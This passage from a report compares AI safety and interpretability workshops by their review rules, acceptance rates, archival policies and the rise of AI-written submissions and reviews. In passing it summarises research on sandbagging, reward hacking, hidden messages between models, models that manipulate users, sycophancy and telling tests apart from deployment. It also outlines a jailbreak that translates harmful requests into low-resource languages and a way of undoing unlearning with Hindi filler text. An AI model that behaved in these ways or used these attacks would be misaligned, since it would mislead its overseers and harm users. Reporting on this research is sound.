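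The two clear cases in 2023 were a study of where in its network Llama 2 produces lies when told to lie, and a benchmark for situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and a model that has it could notice that it is being tested and behave differently. For the benchmark, Laine, Meinke and Evans asked models, among other things, whether a text was likely to have come from training, testing or deployment. Only the most capable models did better than chance.

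By 2024 there was enough of this work for three of the 12 papers to form a small cluster. They were about either sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, or ways of drawing out abilities a model doesn't show. Felix Hofstätter and Teun van der Weij co-wrote all three. Other papers covered reward hacking, hidden messages between models, resistance to alignment training, and whether agents can improve other agents. One of the 12 was a spotlight, on models that learn to manipulate users when trained on their feedback. Three more of the six spotlights were about safety in a broader sense: jailbreaks that use images, the removal of dangerous knowledge from models, and the safety of frontier models in many languages.

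In 2024, fewer titles were about bias than about loss of control, so the counts do not suggest that fairness research crowded out alignment research. Most of the remaining papers belonged to neither group and covered topics such as privacy, hallucination, legal liability, Indonesian machine translation and the use of AI in journalism.

### Independent authors

A paper could reasonably count as independent if at least one author lists a nonprofit, a fellowship or no institution as their affiliation. Affiliations should come from the version presented at the workshop, because fellows change jobs quickly and a later profile may list an AI company or a PhD programme. The NeurIPS list of the 71 papers from 2024 gives authors' names but not their affiliations, so it can't be used for this count, and no published figure seems to exist.

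SoLaR included at least some work by independent researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who led Apollo Research, then a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous behaviour, was an author of a 2024 paper on estimating what agents can do. Guessing the other authors' affiliations from their names or topics would be unreliable. A paper on sandbagging could come from a fellowship, a university or a company, and many fellows are also students who may list their university on the paper. SoLaR clearly accepted the sort of work that independent researchers do, but how much of it they wrote is unknown.

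### What a broad theme offers and what it costs

The best argument for the broad theme is the paper that won the 2023 best-paper award. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data and sent them to GPT-4. The model gave usable help 79% of the time, about as often as with the best jailbreaks then known. Poor coverage of such languages had mainly been a problem for their speakers, but they showed that it had become a safety problem for everyone, because anybody can use a free translation tool. A workshop that brings together researchers working on both problems is a very good place to present that result.

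The idea was still producing results two years later. In a 2025 paper listed in SoLaR's *Accepted Papers*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. With one of these methods, putting Hindi filler text before a question brought the model's accuracy back up to 57.3%.

The workshops also help independent researchers reach established academics. The organisers included several, some from outside the safety field, and a new researcher with no university post has few other chances to show them a paper. Taking part repeatedly could also lead to a larger role. Hannah Rose Kirk had a poster in 2023 on how loosely researchers use the word "alignment", and was an invited speaker a year later. Kirk was not an unknown outsider, though, so this is at most a sign that the organisers paid attention to who had taken part.

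The main drawback is a smaller audience for any one subject. In 2024 all 71 papers shared a two-hour poster session that overlapped with lunch, and 65 of them got no talk. Someone presenting on steganography (hiding messages in ordinary text) would have met some specialists, but also many visitors who first needed to hear why a model might do this. The reviewers were similarly mixed, so an author had to use some of the five pages for motivation that specialist reviewers would take for granted. That may be good practice, but it leaves less room for the result and probably favours projects whose point is obvious to people with no particular view about future systems.

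The 2019 Safe ML workshop had the same problem. Krakovna and the other organisers classified both fairness and reward hacking as problems of specifying what a system is for, yet only one paper in seven was on long-term concerns. SoLaR's share in 2024 was similar, at 12 out of 71, although the two counts use different definitions. It seems that a broad workshop can expect about a sixth of its papers to be on long-term concerns in a good year, and even that isn't guaranteed.

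It is harder to tell whether the two communities learned from each other, and nobody seems to have surveyed the participants. Separate tracks with separate reviewers make sense for judging papers, but they also allow the two groups to attend the same workshop without influencing each other.

### The move to COLM

The organisers don't appear to have given a reason for moving to COLM in 2025. Competition for places at NeurIPS may have been one. NeurIPS (2024) reported receiving more strong workshop proposals on language models than it could accept, and a year earlier the conference had criticised proposals that were too broad or relied on the past success of a series. Both criticisms could have applied to a third SoLaR. The organisers may equally have preferred a conference where everyone works on language models. COLM's *Call for Workshops* forbids proposals that are under review elsewhere,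 so they couldn't have applied to both conferences at once.

COLM 2025 drew over a thousand researchers to Montreal, according to *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a report from CNTR, a Brown University centre on responsible technology. The largest machine-learning conferences draw far more, but the workshop's subject was relevant to nearly everyone at COLM. In the main programme, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic also gave a talk on whether language models are worth their harms and risks.

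The workshop shrank from 71 accepted papers to 25. Without submission figures, it is unclear whether fewer people applied or the organisers became stricter, though they extended the deadline, which suggests that they wanted more papers. About a third of the accepted papers were on jailbreaks, other attacks, refusals or unlearning. In one, Yang, Lee and colleagues found that jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation work about as well as retrying a single-turn attack many times.

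None of the 25 titles was about loss of control, but the invited speakers listed by SoLaR (2025) included David Duvenaud, who spoke about institutions and states seeking power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. An alignment researcher could still hear about catastrophic risk at the workshop, but would have found few authors working on it.

Researchers who wanted a broad workshop at NeurIPS that year could submit to ResponsibleFM instead. Its theme was similar to SoLaR's, and two of its keynote speakers, Bengio and Diyi Yang, had taken part in SoLaR. Nothing indicates that it was a formal successor, however.

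## SafeAI and BlackboxNLP: workshops that publish proceedings

SoLaR's papers were non-archival. Two workshops outside NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have published formal proceedings, which give authors a lasting record but can prevent them from publishing the same work at a main conference. SafeAI ran from 2019 to 2023 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which covers all of AI. BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, has run every year since 2018 alongside natural language processing (NLP) conferences.

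### SafeAI's scope and review

The organisers asked for work on safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards, according to SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. Safety engineering is the discipline of showing that a system such as an aircraft or a railway is safe enough to use. The organisers included people from the French research institute CEA LIST, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and several universities. CSER, the existential-risk centre in Cambridge, co-organised the first edition. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) describes the aims as embedding safety in the wider field and giving safety research a place to publish.

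The website's latest call is for 2023, and there seems to have been no edition since. A different workshop, also called SafeAI, ran at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. It had no formal proceedings, according to its call for papers, so "SafeAI" on a CV is ambiguous without the conference and year.

Authors could submit a technical paper of six to eight pages, a position paper of four to six, or a one-page proposal for a talk. According to SafeAI's *Submissions*, the rules for 2022, each paper would have two or three reviewers. Review was single-blind, so reviewers saw the authors' names, but the organisers also accepted anonymised manuscripts. A researcher without a well-known employer had good reason to send one. Reviewers and organisers had 19 days after the deadline to reach decisions, somewhat less than at SoLaR.

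Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) report in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* that the workshop received 44 submissions and accepted 13 full papers (29.5%), 11 posters and one talk, for an overall acceptance rate of 56.8%. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that the 2023 workshop received 48 submissions and accepted 17 full papers (35%) and 11 posters, for an overall rate of 58%. The full-paper rates aren't far above those of the main conferences, but this doesn't mean that SafeAI was nearly as hard to get into, because acceptance rates depend on who submits as well as on how strict the reviewers are.

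SafeAI gave authors more public criticism than most workshops do. In each themed session, full-paper authors spoke for ten minutes, and then a discussant critically reviewed the session's papers and joined a debate about them. This was useful for anyone working without colleagues in the same field. Poster authors got much less, and in 2021 they had a two-minute pitch.

Reviewers' scores also determined the candidates for the best-paper award. In 2020 and 2021, SafeAI let everyone at the workshop vote on the winner. In 2022 and 2023 only the workshop chairs voted, according to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award*. Winners received a certificate, whereas the ML Safety Workshop had offered prize money.

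### What "archival" meant at SafeAI

The organisers published the proceedings on CEUR-WS, a free online service for workshop proceedings. They called the service archival "in the sense that a paper cannot be removed once it's published", and compared it to a preprint server. Authors kept their copyright and could opt out of the proceedings. The 2020 call had the same terms.

An author could therefore get a full paper reviewed, present it, and still keep it out of the proceedings. Publishing in the proceedings carried some risk, because even if the organisers described CEUR-WS as similar to a preprint server, a later conference might disagree. The series has a serial number like a journal's, and Scopus, a commercial citation database, indexes at least the organisers' summary of one edition, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)* (2020). An editor could reasonably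 treat a paper in the same volume as already published.

The proceedings came out quickly. The first volume appeared on 20 January 2019, a week before the workshop, and the 2023 volume appeared about ten weeks after that year's workshop. Someone who submitted in November could have a citable paper by spring.

### Safety engineering and alignment at SafeAI

SafeAI's programme was mostly safety engineering and robustness work. In 2023, 15 of the 28 papers were in sessions on assessing systems, assuring their safety or estimating their uncertainty. Another ten were in sessions on robustness and attacks. The remaining session had three papers, two of them about learning or checking an agent's reward function.

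The table below counts alignment papers across all five editions. A paper counts if its title concerns an agent's side effects, the goals or preferences that an agent learns or changes, human oversight of AI, or the safety of general or self-modifying AI. The titles for 2019, 2020 and 2022 come from the computer-science bibliography dblp (*SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* and *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*).

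| Edition | Full papers | Posters | Alignment titles | Subject of best paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 12 | 9 | 3 | Detecting backdoors in neural networks |
| 2020 | 12 | 12 | 3 | Uncertainty in machine learning (two winners) |
| 2021 | 13 | 11 | 3 | Predicting crashes in automated driving |
| 2022 | 14 | 10 | 2 | Keeping learning agents out of danger |
| 2023 | 17 | 11 | 2 | Verifying robustness |

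That makes 13 out of 121, or about one in nine. A more generous reader might count 20, including, for example, a 2019 paper on addictive behaviour in learning agents.

Few of the 13 seem to have come from nonprofits. The clearest case is SafeLife, a 2020 environment for studying side effects, whose co-author Peter Eckersley worked at the Partnership on AI. That nonprofit works on responsible AI in general, so it only loosely counts as an alignment nonprofit. There may be others, since dblp doesn't give affiliations. The alignment papers whose affiliations are easy to check came mainly from universities.

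Nonprofits were more visible among the organisers. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute co-edited four of the five volumes. But none of the 53 reviewers thanked in 2023 listed an alignment nonprofit as their employer. About a third worked at companies, including Airbus, Audi, BMW, Renault and Thales. A few well-known alignment researchers did review for SafeAI, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley and, in 2021, Victoria Krakovna.

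These reviewers still accepted some quite abstract alignment work. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that can rewrite themselves. Two of the authors were at the universities of Copenhagen and Oxford, and the third gave no affiliation. Earlier work had proved that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent. They showed that this no longer holds if the agent sometimes chooses slightly worse actions than the best available. Suppose each choice can cost up to ε, and the agent values each step of the future at γ times the step before. After t steps, the most value that self-modification can cost is, up to a constant factor:

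min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this worst-case loss starts at 0.01 and reaches 10, the most the agent could ever have gained, after about 67 steps. With the same numbers, an agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function has a worst-case loss of about 0.2, however long it runs. The result doesn't imply that a typical agent would deteriorate this way.

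Another full paper, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), dealt with the more practical problem of how to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. In one example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The system may then choose a reaction that makes little waste, most of it toxic, over one that makes more waste, all of it harmless. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because at some point the plant stops operating. An engineer at Airbus could follow this argument without any interest in superintelligence, which may partly explain why side effects were SafeAI's most common alignment topic.

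The 2020 edition had a poster on AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model for studying when the most persuasive answer is also accurate. Kovařík and Carey were both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### BlackboxNLP's two routes

BlackboxNLP has run with EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, every year except 2019, when it joined the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ninth edition took place in Budapest in October 2026. The workshop covers how language models work internally, including mechanistic interpretability, and much of the programme is closer to linguistics than to safety. For example, one 2025 paper was about how models predict Chinese classifiers, the words that go between a number and a noun.

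Authors choose between two main routes, which BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) describes in detail.

| | Archival paper | Non-archival extended abstract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length, without references | Up to 8 pages | 2 pages |
| Content | Completed, unpublished research | Work in progress, or work from another venue |
| Review | Double-blind | Not double-blind |
| Publication | ACL Anthology | None |
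| Same paper elsewhere later | No | Yes, if the other venue allows it |

The ACL Anthology is the association's free online archive. Each archival paper has a permanent page in it and belongs to a volume with its own DOI (a permanent identifier) and ISBN, such as the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025). By contrast, the 2025 programme lists extended abstracts by title, without the authors' names.

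BlackboxNLP (2025) reports 99 submissions, from which the organisers accepted 28 full papers, 26 non-archival extended abstracts and three papers for a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem. The overall acceptance rate was 57.6%. The organisers don't say how many of the 99 were full papers. If no paper switched routes, at least 29 submissions were abstracts or shared-task papers, so at most 70 were full papers, and at least 40% of those were accepted. Dividing the 28 accepted full papers by all 99 submissions gives 28%, which makes the archival route look much more selective than it was.

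In 2025 the work closest to alignment appeared mostly as non-archival abstracts. Three of the 26 abstracts were about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and a fourth was about linguistic signs of misalignment. None of the 28 full papers had either subject in its title, although one studied jailbreaks and another backdoors. Alignment researchers may have been saving their full papers for machine-learning conferences, but four abstracts are too few to tell.

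One full paper, by Hanna, Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen, presented an open-source library that alignment researchers can use directly to trace which internal features cause a model's output. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Choosing a route for one paper

A hypothetical researcher finishes a fellowship in July 2026 with one result, which is that suppressing a few internal features in one open model makes it less sycophantic. The researcher has a six-page draft and would like to test more models but hasn't started.

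On the archival route, the researcher submits the anonymised draft by 17 July and hears back on 8 September. If the organisers accept it, the researcher has a permanent, citable publication within months but can't then send the same paper to ICLR or ICML. They could write a second paper with more models and new experiments, but the original finding would no longer be new, so the additions would have to justify a paper by themselves.

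On the non-archival route, they cut the draft to two pages and present it at the same workshop. The full paper remains unpublished, so they can spend the autumn on further models and then submit it to a main conference. If the conference rejects it, they have a talk or a poster to mention but no formal publication. The workshop reviewers will also have seen only two pages, which isn't enough to check the experiments properly.

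Suppose the researcher gives the extended paper a 25% chance at a main conference, about the average rate. With only one attempt and no fallback, they would benefit from waiting only if they valued a main-conference paper more than four times as much as a guaranteed place in the proceedings. In practice they can resubmit, or send the full paper to BlackboxNLP's archival route a year later, so the threshold is lower. Waiting is a greater disadvantage for someone applying for jobs or PhD places that winter. The value of each kind of paper depends on who reads the application, which a later section covers.

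Submitting to both at once only partly avoids the choice. BlackboxNLP allows authors to submit an archival paper that is under review elsewhere, if the other venue agrees. But if BlackboxNLP accepts the paper as archival, they must withdraw it from the other venue. The researcher could therefore have to withdraw a main-conference submission before knowing whether it would have been accepted.

BlackboxNLP sets no limits on posting preprints on either route. Other researchers can therefore read and cite the full result even if the workshop lists only a title. The archival route mainly adds double-blind review of the whole paper and a place in the proceedings.

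BlackboxNLP could raise the two-page limit on its non-archival papers. WiNLP (Widening NLP), another workshop at EMNLP 2026, lets authors make a paper of any permitted length non-archival, including eight-page papers, according to *WiNLP 2026 Workshop - Call for Papers*. With that option, or SafeAI's opt-out, the imagined researcher could have the whole draft reviewed and still send it to a main conference.

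For now, the abstract is probably the better choice for this paper, because the obvious next experiments could make it much stronger. The archival route suits a result that is complete and unlikely to grow, such as a replication. BlackboxNLP added a special track for replications in 2026, with double-blind review and a six-page limit. The organisers were responding to evidence that popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. They acknowledge that replications are hard to publish, so someone who has carefully rerun a well-known experiment gives up little by publishing it archivally.

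## The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024 to 2026

ICML hosted the first workshop devoted to mechanistic interpretability in Vienna on 27 July 2024, when the BlackboxNLP workshop had been running for six years. NeurIPS hosted a second edition in December 2025 and ICML a third in Seoul in July 2026. Submissions rose from 143 to 320 to 801.

By the workshop's third edition, the program chairs often couldn't work out an abstract's claims after reading it three times. They suspected that language models had written many of the submissions. They ran every paper and review through a detector of AI-written text and published the results.

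### Three editions

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind announced the first edition in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024). He described it as the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability and a late sign that the field was gaining legitimacy.

Nanda was one of seven organisers. The others included academics at Oxford, Tel Aviv University and MIT, and two PhD students at Berkeley. On the workshop's website (ICML, 2024), the organisers wrote that industry and academic researchers were working in fairly separate circles with slightly different terminology, and that they wanted to bring the two groups together.

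The 2024 call was unusually open to people without an academic background. Authors could submit a paper of up to four or eight pages on new research, or open-source software, a negative result, a coding tutorial or a clear account of a badly explained concept. The organisers gave as one example the teaching material from ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety. They also invited applications of interpretability that beat simpler methods in a "fair fight".

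Review was double-blind and papers were non-archival. Reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance, and didn't have to read the appendices. The organisers accepted 93 of the 143 submissions, or 65%. They gave $1,750 in prizes, compared with $100,000 at the ML Safety Workshop.

Submissions opened on 12 May and closed on 29 May. OpenReview can take up to two weeks to approve an account for someone without an institutional email address, so the organisers told such people to register by 14 May. An unaffiliated researcher who heard about the workshop a week before submissions closed might not have been able to submit.

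NeurIPS lists twelve organisers for the 2025 edition, five of whom had organised the first. The organisers raised the limit for long papers to nine pages and set a deadline of 22 August. Two weeks before the deadline, they posted a notice welcoming papers under review at NeurIPS and asking anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to volunteer as a reviewer.

*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition, reports that the second drew over 600 people. They planned the 2026 programme around a disagreement between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" approaches. Roughly, ambitious researchers want a full account of how a network works, while pragmatic ones accept a partial understanding if it helps with a real task. The "fair fight" in the 2024 call was an early version of this disagreement.

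The organisers also widened the range of papers they would take. In 2024 they excluded papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal. In the workshop's newsletter, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work at any stage, including papers already accepted by the ICML main conference. Some of the growth in submissions may therefore come from conference papers that the 2024 rules would have excluded.

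Going by the announced deadlines, submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew 2.2-fold in the 15 months between the first two editions and 2.5-fold in the eight and a half months before the third. The doubling time fell from about 13 months to about six and a half. Two more doublings would bring the workshop to around 3,200 submissions, roughly as many as the whole ICLR conference received in 2022.

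Reviewers are the bottleneck. A workshop that follows the NeurIPS standard of three reviews per paper and at most three papers per reviewer needs about as many reviewers as submissions. The 2024 edition would have needed about 140 reviewers, and the 2026 edition more than 700. Few people outside the field can judge whether a claim about a model's internal features is sound, so an open call for volunteers on that scale will bring in many with little experience.

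### The acceptance rate in 2026

The venue in Seoul had room for roughly 200 of the workshop's posters. The chairs didn't want to reject papers that met their standard just because the room was full, so they added a second tier of virtual posters. Area chairs decided whether a paper was good enough, and papers that passed but didn't get an in-person place could be presented online.

The workshop consequently has several acceptance rates. The chairs also desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, which leaves 742 that went to reviewers.

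| Papers counted as accepted | Share of all 801 submissions | Share of the 742 reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-person posters only (about 200) | 25% | 27% |
| In-person and virtual, if there were 125 virtual posters | 41% | 44% |
| In-person and virtual, if there were 150 virtual posters | 44% | 47% |

The last two rows are hypothetical. One author recalled a rate of 44% from the notification email, which seems too high for 200 places. The virtual tier would explain the whole difference if it held about 125 papers (counting only reviewed submissions) or about 150 (counting all submissions). That size is plausible, and nothing else in the chairs' description of the process would produce so large a gap. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the 44% is one person's recollection.

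The workshop's in-person rate of 25% is close to the 26.6% that ICML reported for its main conference, but this is mostly a coincidence. The size of the poster hall determined the workshop's rate, and the area chairs had found the virtual papers good enough to accept, so the similar rates don't show that the workshop had become about as selective. ICML's rate is based on 24,661 submissions. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) gives 23,918, which would make the rate 27.4%.

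The acceptance rate also depends on the quality of the submissions. Suppose that 200 of the 801 papers were too poor for any reviewer to accept. The other 600 papers would then have had a one-in-three chance of an in-person poster. If another 200 equally poor papers arrived the next year, the published rate would fall to 20%, but a competent paper's chances would stay the same. Comparing 65% in 2024 with 25% in 2026 therefore exaggerates how much harder it became to get a good paper in. For most purposes it is better to quote the combined rate, along with the paper's tier.

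The virtual tier lets people who can't afford to travel to Seoul present their work, but they miss the conversations at the posters, which may help a newcomer more than the acceptance does.

### How the detector works and what it can't show

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector, and followed a method that NeurIPS (2026) had developed for its position-paper track, which takes argumentative papers. Pangram splits a paper into chunks, estimates the probability that each chunk contains AI-generated text, and flags any chunk above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of chunks flagged, so a paper with five of its 20 chunks flagged scores 25%.

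This measures how the writing reads. A researcher who had an AI agent run every experiment but wrote up the results by hand would score close to zero, while someone who did months of careful work and let a model rewrite the whole draft could score 100%. The chairs acknowledge this and regard AI assistance with coding, checking mathematics and editing as normal and useful, especially for authors whose first language isn't English.

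The scores also depend heavily on chunk size. With the default chunks of 250 to 350 words, the detector flagged every chunk in 28.2% of the 2026 position papers, but that fell to 2.2% with chunks of about 100 words. Shorter chunks let a detector separate human paragraphs from AI ones, but they also make it miss more AI text. When the NeurIPS chairs tried the shorter chunks on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, the average score was 91% and none reached 100%. Comparing groups of papers that went through the same procedure is safer than relying on an individual paper's exact score.

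Pangram seems to produce few false positives. According to NeurIPS, internal and external audits found a rate below 0.1%. The chairs of the position-paper track also tested it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, all written before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or more. They then had a language model edit human-written passages in various ways. Pangram did not flag proofreading or light copy-editing, but it did flag passages the model had written from a one-sentence plan.

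Those editing tests used only ten passages, taken from papers with a lot of ordinary prose. Mechanistic interpretability papers have more equations, figure captions and standard descriptions of methods, and there is less evidence on how the detector handles these. Pangram's chief executive also gave the workshop chairs free use of the software. The company benefits when people believe AI-written papers are common, although the chairs did the analysis themselves.

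In samples of about a thousand submissions to the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share scoring at least 50% on the same detector rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Any change at the workshop was part of a wider change in how people write papers, and can't be attributed to its light review or its openness to beginners.

### What the chairs found in the submissions

Before review began, the chairs ran two automated screens. One flagged abstracts that the detector scored as heavily AI-generated, and the other checked every bibliography for nonexistent references. One of the chairs then looked at each flagged paper. They desk-rejected a paper only if its abstract was incomprehensible or its citations were egregiously fabricated, which resulted in 59 rejections, 7.4% of the total.

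An author whose prose only sounded like a chatbot's could therefore still get a review. The NeurIPS position-paper track was much stricter. Its rules required people to write the final text themselves, and its chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for apparent violations. The workshop's approach was more forgiving to honest authors, but many bad papers reached reviewers, who complained about the time they spent on them.

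Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (around 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (nearly 200), accounting for just over a quarter of the workshop's growth. Papers with two or more authors more than quadrupled, from about 130 to about 610, which was nearly twice the total number of submissions in 2025.

Submissions from people who were first author of more than one paper at the same edition rose from about 6% of the total in 2024 to 19% in 2026. One person was first author of six papers. Single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors both scored as more AI-generated than the average submission.

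Independent researchers are not always solo authors, since fellows usually publish with their mentors and nonprofit researchers often work in teams. An unaffiliated person working alone is the most likely of the three to submit a solo paper, and may now get a reviewer who has already read several bad solo papers that week. Double-blind review gives some protection because it hides the number of authors as well as their names.

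Papers that read as heavily AI-generated had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written. Over 90% of spotlight papers, the few that the workshop rated highest, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-generated. AI-detection scores were higher in each lower tier and highest among rejected and desk-rejected papers.

For the desk-rejected papers this is partly circular, since the chairs used the same detector to choose which abstracts to inspect. The spotlight result doesn't have that problem, but it has several possible explanations. Researchers with a strong result may be more willing to spend a week writing it up. Reviewers may dislike the style and mark down sound work. Or people who let a model write the paper may also have let it choose the question and interpret the results. The chairs saw abstracts that nobody could follow, which makes the last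 explanation likely for the worst papers, but the scores alone can't distinguish between the three.

The chairs had hoped to print some of the highest-scoring abstracts so that readers could judge for themselves, but nearly all the authors refused permission.

### AI-written reviews

The chairs scored the reviews in the same way. The detector rated almost every 2024 review as human-written. In 2026, it flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews and every chunk in 17%. These figures are coarser than those for papers because a review may have only a few chunks, so one misclassified chunk can change its score a lot.

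The main conferences have the same problem, despite their heavier review. Pangram examined the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated.

If the 17% of reviews that are AI-written are spread at random and each paper gets three reviews, about 43% of papers will get at least one AI-written review. Many newcomers submit partly for the feedback, and they would have a good chance of receiving some that they could have got by asking a chatbot themselves.

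AI-written reviews may also distort the decisions. The mean recommendation for heavily AI-generated papers was 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human reviews. The chairs included only papers and reviews that the detector classified with confidence.

That gap of 0.74 points could have arisen because reviewers who rely on a chatbot happened to receive better papers. To check this, the chairs compared the two kinds of review within each of the 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one of each. The AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average, and were also higher on all four component ratings.

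Because both kinds of review were of the same paper, differences in quality between papers can't explain this result. But the sample is only 24, and part of the gap could come from the reviewers, since people who hand their reviews to a model may be more generous or less expert than those who don't. The comparison also doesn't show by itself that models prefer text written by models. If AI-written reviews were equally generous to human-written papers, the cause would be general leniency. A smaller gap on human-written papers would point to a preference for the style.

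The practical effect is much the same either way. With three reviews per paper, replacing one human review with one that is 1.38 points higher raises the average by 0.46. An area chair who relies on the average could accept a paper that three human reviewers would have rejected. In 2026 the area chairs apparently caught most such papers, since heavily AI-generated work did badly overall. Catching them will be harder if the share of AI-written reviews keeps rising, because area chairs will have fewer human reviews for comparison.

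### Naming the authors of rejected papers

The chairs think authors should take responsibility for any paper they put their names to, which means at least knowing what is in it and being able to defend it. Most workshops reveal only the accepted papers, so a person can submit six careless ones and lose nothing. The chairs suggest keeping review double-blind but afterwards publishing every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names. Workshops could also publish the reviews and the results of automated checks, such as AI-text scores and warnings about invented references.

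ICLR already discloses who wrote rejected papers. In explaining its 2027 rules, ICLR argues that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to have their names on it whatever the outcome.

Making rejections public would hurt newcomers more than established researchers. One rejection matters little to a professor with a hundred papers, but if someone is straight out of a fellowship, the rejected paper may be the first result a future employer finds. Newer researchers are also more likely to submit half-finished work to find out whether it is any good, which is one purpose of workshops. Publishing the AI-text scores would be even worse, because the detector can't distinguish a fraud from a careful researcher who had a model rewrite their English.

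However, outsiders could check the reviewing, and a fair review of a promising but flawed paper might help its author.

More importantly, naming people may not work. It deters those who have or want a reputation in the field, but not someone who wants a line on a CV and never expects to meet the reviewers. ICLR has named its rejected authors for years and still found it needed to limit submissions.

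*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers on OpenReview throughout the year, has a gentler version. According to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, rejected papers stay online, but authors can choose to remain anonymous. If they reveal their names, they can't submit a revised version. Anonymity protects beginners but removes most of the deterrent.

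### Limits on submissions

TMLR also limits how much each person can submit, after single-author papers there increased 13-fold in one year. Every author now has a yearly budget, and each submission uses part of the budget of everyone on the paper. It uses less of each person's budget when the paper has more authors. TMLR sets N₁ = 2 and N₉ = 9, so someone who only writes alone can submit two papers a year, and someone who only writes in teams of nine can submit nine.

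A solo paper therefore uses half of an author's yearly allowance, and a nine-author paper uses a ninth of each author's. Someone who submits one solo paper can still join four nine-author papers but not five, since 1/2 + 4/9 is just under 1. Reviewers and action editors, who handle papers for the journal, get twice the allowance. Desk-rejected papers count in full.

The rule penalizes an individual for working alone, but it lets a group submit more papers if its members write separately. Nine people can submit 18 papers a year if they write separately, but only nine if they write everything together. The rule mainly stops one person from submitting many papers or adding their name to everyone else's.

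Most newcomers would hardly notice such a limit at a workshop, because they have one paper to submit. Fellows could run into it through their mentors, because every author needs enough budget left. If a mentor supervises several projects a year, the papers finished in spring may use up the mentor's budget and leave a fellow who finishes in December unable to submit. With teams of four, the mentor's limit would be between two and nine papers a year, or twice that if the mentor reviews for the journal.

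Around 150 submissions to the 2026 workshop came from people who were first author of more than one. Limiting each of them to one would have cut the total by at least 75 papers, to somewhat over 700. That is still more than twice the number in 2025, and too many to manage. But the limit would have removed some of the worst papers while barely affecting anyone who submitted only one, so it would be better for newcomers than publishing their rejections.

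ICLR's limit of one paper for new authors is harsher. It applies to papers with no author whose publication record qualifies them to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no such author. Those that went to full review were accepted at around half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. ICLR says many of them were nevertheless excellent.

Under this rule, a fellow with an established mentor can submit several papers because the mentor qualifies, while two unaffiliated researchers with equally good work can submit only one. ICLR admits that the policy will hurt some people, including junior researchers with a backlog of good papers and experts from other fields. Adding a qualified reviewer as a "gift" author removes the limit, so reviewers could sell the use of their names. Unaffiliated researchers are probably the most tempted to make such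 a deal. ICLR says it is watching for these arrangements and asks people to report them.

### Separate venues for AI-assisted work

Another proposal, from a reader of the chairs' study, is to set up venues that accept or even encourage heavy AI assistance. Authors could share such work openly instead of disguising it, and reviewers at existing workshops would see less of it. Safety research might particularly benefit if AI systems can already speed it up, as supporters hope.

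It is hard to decide who belongs in which venue, because most researchers now use AI for something and authors can't be relied on to sort themselves. In the NeurIPS position-paper track, the detector flagged at least half of the text in 22 desk-rejected papers whose authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared any use. If the separate venue has less prestige, people who used AI heavily will keep sending their papers to the ordinary one without disclosing it.

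Honest newcomers would then be the most likely to end up in the less respected venue. A researcher in Jakarta who did every experiment by hand but used a model to turn the draft into fluent English might disclose this and be sent there, while a less honest author could hide the same use and go unnoticed. The venue would also need reviewers willing to read the papers that everyone else had tried to avoid.

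A workshop could ban AI-written text, as the position-paper track did, but this would burden anyone who had to prove their innocence. NeurIPS allowed appeals for 123 submissions, but asked for a version history with the drafts from before and just after any AI editing, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. A well-run research group might have these records, but someone writing a first paper alone probably wouldn't have known to keep them. A workshop that adopts such a rule should at least tell authors, when the call opens, what to save.

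### An interpretability conference

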